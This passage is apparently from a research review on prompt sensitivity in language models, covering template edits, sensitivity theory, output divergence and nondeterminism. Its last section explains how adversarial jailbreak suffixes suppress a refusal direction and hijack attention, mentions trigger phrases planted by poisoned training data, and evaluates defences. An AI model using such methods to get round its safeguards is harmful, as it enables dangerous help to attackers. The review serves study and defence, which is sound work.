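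Reordering much of a template moved the vector more than changing a few tokens. The position of an edit also mattered, but its effect varied by model family. In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, replacing a word in the second half of the template had more effect than replacing one in the first half. In the larger ones, the first half mattered about as much or more. The older GPT-2 and Pythia families showed no such change with size. The paper's main text and appendix give opposite results on whether reordering tokens moves the vector more than replacing them.

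A longer move doesn't always mean a larger change in the output. Liu and Chu report longer moves for spelling errors than for paraphrases, but in tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, spelling errors changed Llama 3's output probabilities slightly less than paraphrases did.

### Does the distance cause the change?

Mathematics alone can't settle this. The Taylor expansion is accurate only for short steps, and a distance of 70 is unlikely to be short. A strict upper limit would have to use the steepest gradient anywhere on the line between the two vectors, which could be much larger than the gradient at h₀. Even a valid limit is a poor guide to the typical change, which also depends on the angle between the step and the gradient. The vectors in the larger of these models have about 2,500 dimensions, and in a space of that size the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/50.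 An edit that moved the vector in a random direction would therefore produce about a fiftieth of the change that the limit allows.

The calculation also tracks only one token, usually the letter of the right answer, whereas a change of answer depends on how the letters' probabilities compare. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option, so they differ in how likely the model is to write a letter next. If a template makes every letter less likely by the same factor, the measured log probability falls but the choice stays the same. This may be why Liu and Chu found that the template usually explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. Hua and colleagues found the same problem with log-likelihood scoring.

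Liu and Chu also found that, within each family of models, a higher limit went with a higher PromptSensiScore. This is encouraging, but each family had only two or three models.

The other is an experiment that took one version of a prompt, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from the other version, and ran the remaining layers as usual. This makes the distance between the two versions' vectors at that layer zero. The table gives the results for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, along with the corresponding factor by which the probability of the right answer differed between the two versions.

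| Layer of the replacement | Average difference in log probability | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Replacing the vector reduced the difference in all 11 models, and more so in deeper layers. Liu and Chu take this as proof that the distance between the vectors causes the sensitivity. But the new vector carries over whatever the network has already computed from the other prompt, including much of its answer. Near the output, the replacement therefore makes the two results agree almost completely, whatever caused them to differ. The experiment confirms what was already fairly clear, that the difference passes through these vectors. To show that the distance itself causes the sensitivity, researchers would need to bring the vectors closer together without copying the answer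 across.

Han and colleagues tried a similar replacement at the tokens where the two versions of a problem differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none of 60 for Qwen2.5-7B. They infer that the fault is confined to a few layers in Llama and spread across many in the others. Qwen's result is puzzling because a replacement in the earliest layers should come close to restoring the original problem. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can change the number of tokens, so the two versions may not have lined up. Both studies used small models, and it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest commercial models.

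### A bias towards low sensitivity

Theoretical work on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, seems to point in the opposite direction. Most of it concerns simple functions of strings of ones and zeros. The sensitivity of a function at one string is the number of positions where flipping that single bit changes the output. Averaging over all strings of length *n* gives the average sensitivity:

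AS(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f)

Here s(x, f) is the sensitivity of the function *f* at the string *x*. The table shows three standard examples.

| Function | What it computes | Average sensitivity | For 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | whether the number of ones is even | n | 101 |
| MAJORITY | whether there are more ones than zeros | grows with √n | 8 |
| FIRST | the first bit | 1 | 1 |

Researchers had long known that transformers struggle to learn PARITY, although suitable parameters exist. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why. They consider what happens to the output when someone nudges all the parameters very slightly in a random direction. For very long inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least roughly

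average sensitivity / n

This equals one for PARITY, however small the nudge, but shrinks towards zero for MAJORITY and FIRST as inputs get longer. A transformer that computes PARITY therefore sits at an isolated point, where almost any adjustment stops it from computing the function, and training is unlikely to find that point. Less sensitive functions occupy broad, flat regions that training can reach more easily.

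Experiments by Hahn and Rofin support this. They created random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. When the transformers labelled all the strings, their answers were less sensitive than the original function's, and training on fewer strings made them less sensitive still.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with random parameters will almost certainly have some long inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The paper concludes that no transformer can learn a function that lacks such inputs once the strings are long enough. This rules out learning PARITY, but also FIRST, which transformers learn well in practice. The theorem must therefore apply only to inputs longer than those in the experiments,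 which is a reason to be cautious about applying such results to ordinary prompts.

This bias can be harmful. When the inputs in the training data contain random errors, the best guess averages over what the true input might have been, and that average is usually less sensitive than the true function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers tend to learn something like the average, and that they did worse on functions where the average and the true function differed more in sensitivity. The bias might also contribute to the failures with negation. A second "not" cancels the first, so working out the effect of several negations is a PARITY problem, and a network with this bias would more easily learn to ignore the word. This is speculative, since few sentences contain more than two negations and the theorems concern very long inputs.

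### How both can be true

MAJORITY shows how a function can be stable on average but fragile on particular inputs. In a string of 101 bits, a single flip can change the result only when the vote is 51 to 50, which happens in about 16% of strings. In those strings, flipping any of the 51 bits on the winning side reverses the result, so about half of all possible one-bit edits change it. The lead in votes corresponds to the margin in a network, which can likewise be insensitive to most edits but very sensitive when two answers are nearly tied.

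"Low" sensitivity is also relative. Across all strings, a random flip changes the majority 8% of the time, compared with about 50% for a function chosen at random, so MAJORITY is insensitive by the standards of the theory. But a language model that changed its answer after 8% of harmless edits would be unreliable. Paraphrase studies have reported a range of rates that includes 8%, although a paraphrase usually changes several tokens at once.

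An average over positions can also hide large differences. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens had the most, but every token had some. In such a model, an edit at a random place would usually have little effect, while a change to the end of the prompt could have a large one. These measurements used gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, so they may not predict the effect of replacing the whole token.

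The theory also covers a different setting from the prompt experiments. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that the sensitivity theory covers only functions of bit strings, with every string equally likely. Real prompts are far from random. Hahn and Rofin's proofs also apply to networks that read the whole input at once and give a single output, whereas chat models read from left to right and write many tokens.

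Writing out intermediate steps can make a sensitive task easier. A transformer can compute PARITY if it writes down a running answer after every bit, because each entry depends only on the next bit and the previous entry. Hahn and Rofin trained networks this way on inputs of up to about 300 bits and found no isolated points. However, one wrong entry makes every later entry wrong until a second mistake cancels it.

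## How do small differences grow as a model writes?

Each token a model writes becomes part of its context, so two runs that differ in a single token continue from different inputs, and nothing ensures that their outputs will converge.

Even a very small chance of parting at each token adds up over a long answer. Suppose that two runs choose different tokens with probability *h* at every step. The chance that they have parted within *n* tokens is

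P(parted) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If *h*, the chance that two runs diverge at each token, is 0.1%, the chance that they have diverged is about 10% after 100 tokens, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. In real runs, *h* varies from token to token, because runs diverge where two tokens are almost equally likely, and at most steps one token is far more likely than the rest. But the formula still shows why a reply of several pages is harder to reproduce than a one-letter answer.

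Two texts can part and still reach the same conclusion, so the chance of different answers is

P(different answers) = P(parted) × P(different answers, once parted)

How often diverging texts end in different answers varies widely. In the test by Du and colleagues that changed only the number format, 42 of the 59 pairs of TinyLlama texts that diverged, or 71%, ended in different answers. With Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems, only 26.2% of the pairs were identical, but in 97.6% of all pairs both programs passed the tests or both failed, so only about 3% of the pairs that diverged had different results.

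Part of the contrast comes from the measure, since two programs can more easily have the same pass-or-fail result than two solutions can have the same numerical answer. The models also differ in ability. TinyLlama solved only about 2% of such arithmetic problems in a related test, so its two solutions were unlikely to both reach the right answer.

### Tokens that decide the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the positions where a different choice changes the outcome. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to very different final answers. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and had GPT-3.5 answer each one. At every position in the answer, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times. A second model extracted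 the final answers. The probability of a final answer *A* at that position is then

P(A) = Σ P(w) · P(A | w)

The sum runs over the possible tokens *w*. If P(A) jumps between one position and the next, the text has passed a fork.

One question required the name of an American actress born on a particular day in 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, almost every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9, the correct option. It then chose "9" (54% probable) over "8" (29%) as the next digit, and its final answer was 9.8.

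Other forks look trivial. In an arithmetic problem about electricity, an opening bracket after the words "weekly consumption" affected whether the most likely answer was $3,528 or $504, both of which were wrong.

The table shows how common forks were. The middle column counts answers in which a statistical test found at least one abrupt change along the text the model actually wrote. The last column estimates how often a newly sampled answer would contain no token that greatly changes the outcome. With two possible answers, "greatly" means a shift at least as large as one from 50–50 to 92–8.

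| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Chance of avoiding a major fork |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip puzzles | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Short stories | 7% | 27% |

The coin-flip puzzles have no abrupt changes but still have a low chance of avoiding a fork, because the last column includes tokens the model could have chosen but didn't. Each of these tokens may be unlikely, but their probabilities accumulate over the text.

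If several answers are likely when a model starts writing and one is almost certain by the end, the probabilities have to shift somewhere in between. Surprisingly, they often shift at a single token, sometimes one unrelated to the question. The analysis used about a million tokens per question and cost about two dollars each time, which explains the small sample. Newer models may behave differently.

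*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from Llama-3.2-3B. In one arithmetic problem, the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. The paper presents three such cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often a comma changes the answer.

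### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same text

At a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions therefore matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from an AI company, argues that small numerical differences arise mainly because a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A common explanation is instead that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. The post argues that this is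 not the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

The company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That first split changed the wording but not the facts. When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software is slower, though. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

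Batch size doesn't always make a difference. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight changed the text, starting at token 58. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists other causes of differing output, including GPU models, driver versions and software updates. Users of a commercial service usually control none of these.

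*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models using greedy decoding and 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of them, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered 500 mathematics problems. When the calculations used BF16, a common 16-bit format, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere across the 12 setups. With 32-bit calculations, only 2.2% did.

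In one example, a very small numerical difference changed which word the model ranked first. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The original gap corresponds to 0.125 in logits, which is exactly the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step probably closed it.

On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the setups, about the same as if a coin toss decided whether each answer was right. For Qwen2.5-7B, which answers without long reasoning, it was 1.7 points. On the 500-problem set, the standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.8 points, respectively, so averaging over more problems hides most of the instability.

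### What to compare an edit with

Because the same prompt can produce different answers, a study that edits a prompt and counts the changes will include some that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model that samples its answers gets a question right with probability *p* under the original prompt and *q* under the edited one. If wrong answers all count as the same, the expected disagreement is

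two runs of the original prompt: 2p(1 − p)

one run of each prompt: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If *p* is 90% and *q* is 80%, the edit appears to have a flip rate of 26%. But two runs of the original prompt would disagree 18% of the time, so the edit adds only eight percentage points. Researchers need to run the original prompt repeatedly to measure this baseline.

Even when the prompt stays the same, a model's output can vary. This baseline variation is smaller at temperature zero, but it may not be zero. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) changed only how requests were grouped into batches, and 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy answers to 256 arithmetic problems changed. Du and colleagues found that switching number formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B was right on 19 of 100 problems. It got nine right only in one format and ten only in the other, so its scores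 were almost the same, at 27% and 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 66% with its normal chat format, only 2% of the problems switched between right and wrong.

A baseline from one model or setup is therefore a poor guide to the baseline for another. The extra space that Salinas and Morstatter added to ChatGPT's prompts changed about 5% of its predictions, a rate that would be well above some of these baselines and far below others.

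Software that makes every run identical removes this noise, so any change in the answer comes from the edit. But the original answer may have been so nearly tied with another that a different rounding order would also have changed it. Researchers could test whether an edit matters more than an arbitrary change by comparing its effect with that of changing the batch size or number format. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over several sampled answers and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit calculations when a test relies on a single greedy run.

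### The search for chaos

Several papers describe the growth of small differences as chaos. In a chaotic system, nearby starting points move apart exponentially, even though fixed rules determine every step:

d(t) ≈ d(0) · exp(λt)

Here d(t) is the distance between two runs after t steps, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate per step. Differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. With λ = 0.3, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach 1% in about 107 steps.

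Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to apply this to language models in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They studied how vectors change from layer to layer in a Qwen2 model and concluded that language models are chaotic systems. The vectors' length grew by about 32% per layer in the first ten layers and by about 8% per layer after that. This growth is weak evidence for chaos, because two vectors can both get longer without pointing in more different directions. They also reported that small changes to the starting values substantially affected the model's reasoning. However, their exponent describes change across only 40 layers, while a true Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average.

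In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a tiny random vector to the prompt's numerical representation in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, then generated text with greedy decoding. In about 90% of cases, the original and altered runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the internal difference between them sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs diverged abruptly.

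They also measured how much each part of the network could change the size of a small difference. Attention and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, could both enlarge it at nearly every layer. Normalization, which rescales the vectors, reduced it. According to the abstract, residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, also promote stability. According to the main text, they instead allow a difference to persist, which is more convincing because they pass the input on unchanged. Across the whole network, a difference grew in the first few layers, levelled off, and then shrank near the output.

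Attention also mattered because it carries the difference from the prompt to later tokens. When Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a medium-sized window of recent tokens, the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it could change a token. With a large window, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged after a delay.

### The role of temperature

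Jones avoided the jumps by feeding the model, after each step, the average of all possible next tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one chosen token. Some recent reasoning methods do something similar. The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the last, so the loop applies the same rule at every step and has a measurable Lyapunov exponent.

A small change in the input to this loop changes the next input by

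change out = (1/T) × C × J × change in

*J* is the network's response to the change, and *C* is the covariance of the token vectors, which is large when several different tokens compete. If only two tokens compete, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, *C* is proportional to p(1 − p). Temperature has the following effect on two tokens whose logits differ by one:

| Temperature | Probability of the leading token | p(1 − p)/T |
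|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |
| 0.65 | 82% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.025 |

At a low temperature, one token is so much more likely than the rest that a small change has almost no effect. At a very high temperature, the probabilities barely depend on the logits. Chaos should therefore appear in between, and in four long sweeps Jones found it at temperatures between roughly 0.6 and 1.9. It did not simply disappear in larger models. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state also pushed the loop into or out of chaos. In the model Jones studied most closely, the vector did this mainly by spreading probability over more tokens.

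Rounding differences changed the text of chaotic loops far more often than that of loops that had settled into repetition. With 64-bit calculations, changing the batch layout changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repetitive ones.

### Does the analogy hold for ordinary text?

The definition of chaos doesn't fit an ordinary reply well. A Lyapunov exponent describes how a vanishingly small difference grows or shrinks over unlimited time, but a reply ends after a finite number of tokens. Each token also lengthens the context, so the system itself keeps changing. Jones says ordinary generation is a different system from the one in the experiments.

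The smallest possible change to written text is one token, so two texts can't differ by a vanishingly small amount. Jaca and colleagues found that an exponential curve generally fitted their data badly, and they accept that discrete tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the overall exponent. They suggest counting the tokens before two runs first differ, which seems more useful because this count is directly related to the chance that the runs diverge at each token.

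Their perturbations also don't correspond to any text a user could type, since they move vectors only a ten-thousandth of a unit away from those of real words. Replacing even one token moves its vector much farther, perhaps enough to change the interpretation of the prompt immediately. The experiments are therefore a better model of rounding errors than of rewording.

Chaos in the loop also did not predict mistakes in ordinary answers. Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B 4,000 multiplication problems and found that it was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic. Once Jones accounted for the problems' difficulty, the model was 0.15 points more accurate on those prompts, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

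### Does long reasoning amplify errors or correct them?

Long reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge. Divergence also seems more likely at each token, because Yuan and colleagues found that the leading tokens were often nearly tied in reasoning models. Du and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size. The reasoning models produced identical text in both number formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often, and had very narrow margins between the leading tokens 1.7 times as often. A wrong early step can also determine the conclusion, as in the Mia Sara example.

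The best evidence that reasoning keeps small differences from changing the final answer comes from Jones, who changed the batch layout for three reasoning models solving arithmetic problems. When the models sampled ordinary tokens, 10 to 22% of the final answers changed. But all 132 changes were on problems where at least one run hit its length limit. On the 477 problems that finished within the limits both times, no answer changed. With the averaged tokens, 3 of 480 answers changed.

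This is encouraging, but problems that a model finishes quickly are probably easier. When Jones raised the limit on reasoning from 1,536 to 4,096 steps for one of the models, 17% of its sampled answers still changed. Reaching the same answer also doesn't prove that a model corrected a mistake, because both runs may have used valid reasoning.

Reasoning may be better at correcting for rounding differences than at repairing a damaged prompt. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned at length, though some of the errors had changed numbers that reasoning could not recover. But in the experiments by Ge and colleagues, the order or framing of gambles hardly affected reasoning models' choices. A more direct way to test whether reasoning corrects errors would be to insert a wrong step into a model's reasoning and count how often the model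 still reaches the right answer.

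## What do adversarial suffixes show about the worst case?

Most of the experiments described so far measure the average case, meaning how much a model's output changes under edits that ordinary users might make. An attacker cares about the worst case, the single edit with the largest effect. If e(s) is the effect of adding a string *s* to a prompt, and P(s) is the chance that a user would write that string, then

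average case = Σ P(s) · e(s)

worst case = the largest e(s) for any *s*

A string that nobody would type adds almost nothing to the average, however large its effect, but it can still determine the worst case.

Adversarial suffixes are the best-known example. An automated search finds a string, usually gibberish, that makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request when it is added to the end. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which suffixes of only 20 tokens got GPT-3.5 to comply with up to 84% of such requests. Twenty tokens is more than a minimal edit, but the wording of the request stays the same. By the standard of proportion, the effect is clearly a fault, because gibberish after a request for explosives is no reason to help and is, if anything, evidence of an attack.

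### More strings than anyone can test

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ of them stopped a model from refusing, there would be 10⁵⁰ such strings, but nobody would ever find one by chance.

Suppose a tester tries *n* random strings and none of them causes a failure. If a share *p* of all strings causes failures, the chance of this result is

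P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

This is above 5% as long as *p* is below about 3/n. Testing 132,000 random strings, the number of prompts in the study by Xie and colleagues, could rule out only a share above about one in 44,000. There could still be up to 2 × 10⁹⁵ harmful strings. Tests on random rewordings are even weaker for this purpose, because rewordings are fluent sentences and never include the gibberish.

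The most extreme effect can also be far larger than any in a random sample. If the effects followed a bell curve, the largest among 1,000 random strings would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest among 10¹⁰⁰ would be about 21. If one standard deviation shifted the gap between refusing and complying by half a logit, those effects would be about 1.6 and 10.5 logits. A model that refuses with a probability of 99.99% has a margin of 9.2 logits, so it would easily pass a test on the 1,000 strings, but at least one of the 10¹⁰⁰ would make it more likely to comply than refuse.

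Real effects may not follow a bell curve that far from the mean, and counting strings doesn't prove that a harmful one exists. But automated searches have found harmful strings for many models.

Attackers can also create such a string by adding training examples that teach a model to behave differently whenever a trigger phrase appears. Ordinary tests can miss the trigger because the model behaves normally on every prompt that doesn't contain it.

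### A direction associated with refusal

Interpretability research gives a partial explanation of why these suffixes work. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal vectors near the end of harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

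r = mean vector for harmful requests − mean vector for harmless requests

They call *r* the refusal direction. When they removed this component from a model's vectors, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, one altered model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They then tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. For each version, they measured how closely the model's vector at the last token pointed along *r*. The value stayed high with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. So the drop wasn't caused merely by adding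 length or gibberish.

The researchers had picked *r* because it controls refusal, so any suffix that prevents refusal would probably lower it. How the drop happened is more informative than the drop itself. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended mainly to the suffix, which left less attention for the rest of the prompt, and they contributed much less to *r*.

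This part of the work covers one suffix and one small model. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Suffixes that dominate attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 suffixes rather than one in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, mainly on Gemma2-2B, another small open model. They searched for each suffix using only one harmful request, but most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

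In a chat model, a few template tokens separate the user's message from the reply. In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, and nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text made an attack fail only occasionally. The researchers also used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. In most pairs, the model then complied. The copy may carry over much of the answer, as in Liu and Chu's vector replacements, so the blocking experiment is stronger evidence that attention from the suffix to the template tokens matters.

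To measure how much of the attention output came from the suffix, they calculated a dominance score at the last template token:

D(suffix) = (S · Y) / (Y · Y)

*Y* is the total vector that attention adds at that position, and *S* is the part from the suffix. The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to one. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's score is 12/16, or 0.75, and the score for the rest is 0.25.

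The study compared adversarial suffixes with random characters, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten instructions to comply, all on the same 30 harmful requests. In the upper half of the network, the adversarial suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output as any other kind of text, and in some layers they accounted for nearly all of it.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 at layer 20, where the link was among the strongest. This correlation is moderate, so dominance explains only part of why some suffixes work more widely than others. The pattern also held among attempts that the model refused, so it wasn't just a by-product of the model complying. Results were similar in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

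### More than one direction

Later work supports the link with the refusal direction but makes the picture more complicated. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and tested them on requests for which they had not been designed. For each combination, they measured how far the suffix pushed the model's vector away from refusal:

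push = (vector without the suffix − vector with the suffix) · r

In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to succeed. The size of the push was the strongest predictor of success in three of them, but in Vicuna, how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction predicted success better. With the other factors held at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by about 37 in Llama 2. Together, the measured factors explained 69% of the variation in Qwen but only 19% in Llama 3.2, so much of what makes a suffix work in Llama 3.2 remains unknown.

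Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for sets of directions b₁ to bₙ such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

could control refusal. Such a set of combinations forms a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

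Directions at right angles can still interact, because later layers mix them. The researchers therefore looked for directions where removing one didn't change how strongly the other appeared in any layer, and found several that each affected refusal. To check that text could influence one of these directions, they searched for suffixes that suppressed it, and these got the model to comply 36% of the time. Because the researchers used the same target replies to find every direction, the directions may be less distinct than they appear.

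Some of the difference may lie in how a model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in a model's activations that correspond to 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. But pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, for instance from a moral objection to a confused reply.

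This reconciles the two views fairly well, at least for the study's three models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. A single dominant control can exist even if several internal signals feed into it. After the safety direction was removed, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

A model may also recognize that a request is harmful and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some attacks lower the model's internal refusal signal but leave its harm signal largely intact. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) describes an attack on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller drop in the harm signal than some other attacks caused. However, *HARC* (2026) found that other attacks suppress the harm signal, or both signals. Most of these attacks used fluent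 text instead of gibberish, so adversarial suffixes may work differently.

If the harm signal often survives, a separate program could read it and block the reply. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests such a detector. Adding 50 harmless tokens to an attack lowered the detector's score by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale that combines missed attacks and false alarms, and adding 200 lowered it by 4.8. This is an average-case result because the added tokens did not come from a search for strings that fool the detector.

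### Damping the abnormal attention

The attention findings suggest a more direct defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. The method needs no training and no check for whether a prompt contains a suffix. They tried it on 1,500 attack prompts per model and on two tests of ordinary ability, AlpacaEval (following instructions) and MMLU.

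| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

A loss of one or two points is small for a defense that prevents more than half of the successful attacks. But the suffixes came from searches against the undamped models. A search against the damped model might find strings that work without such strong attention, so these figures don't measure the damped model's worst case.

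### Voting over altered copies

Adversarial suffixes are very sensitive to small edits. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer them all. It then checks whether most of the replies are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority.

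If each altered copy has a probability α of producing a safe reply, the chance that the defence works with *N* copies is

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it works only 37% of the time, which is slightly worse than using one altered copy. Voting therefore helps only if the random changes defeat the attack more than half the time.

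Using ten copies also requires generating ten times as many replies, and ordinary users receive answers to damaged prompts. If 10% of characters change, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵). That is much more damage than the typing errors that lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Robey and colleagues call the loss in ordinary performance modest and say better settings can reduce it. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off unfavourable and replaces the random characters with paraphrases and summaries.

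SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that success falls quickly but not to zero. For one kind of edit on Llama 2, the fitted curve was

success rate = 0.292 · exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

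That gives about 4% after six changed characters and never less than 1.3%. They therefore propose a weaker guarantee that allows for a small share of altered suffixes still working. This is more realistic, but someone has to estimate that share from known suffixes. The guarantee no longer covers the strict worst case, because an attacker could find a suffix that keeps working after changes more often than the estimate allows.

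### A guarantee for every short suffix

The erase-and-check method from Kumar and colleagues works regardless of how fragile a suffix is. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a fixed number *d*. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. When an attacker adds a suffix of at most *d* tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system will reject the prompt if the filter recognizes that request as harmful.

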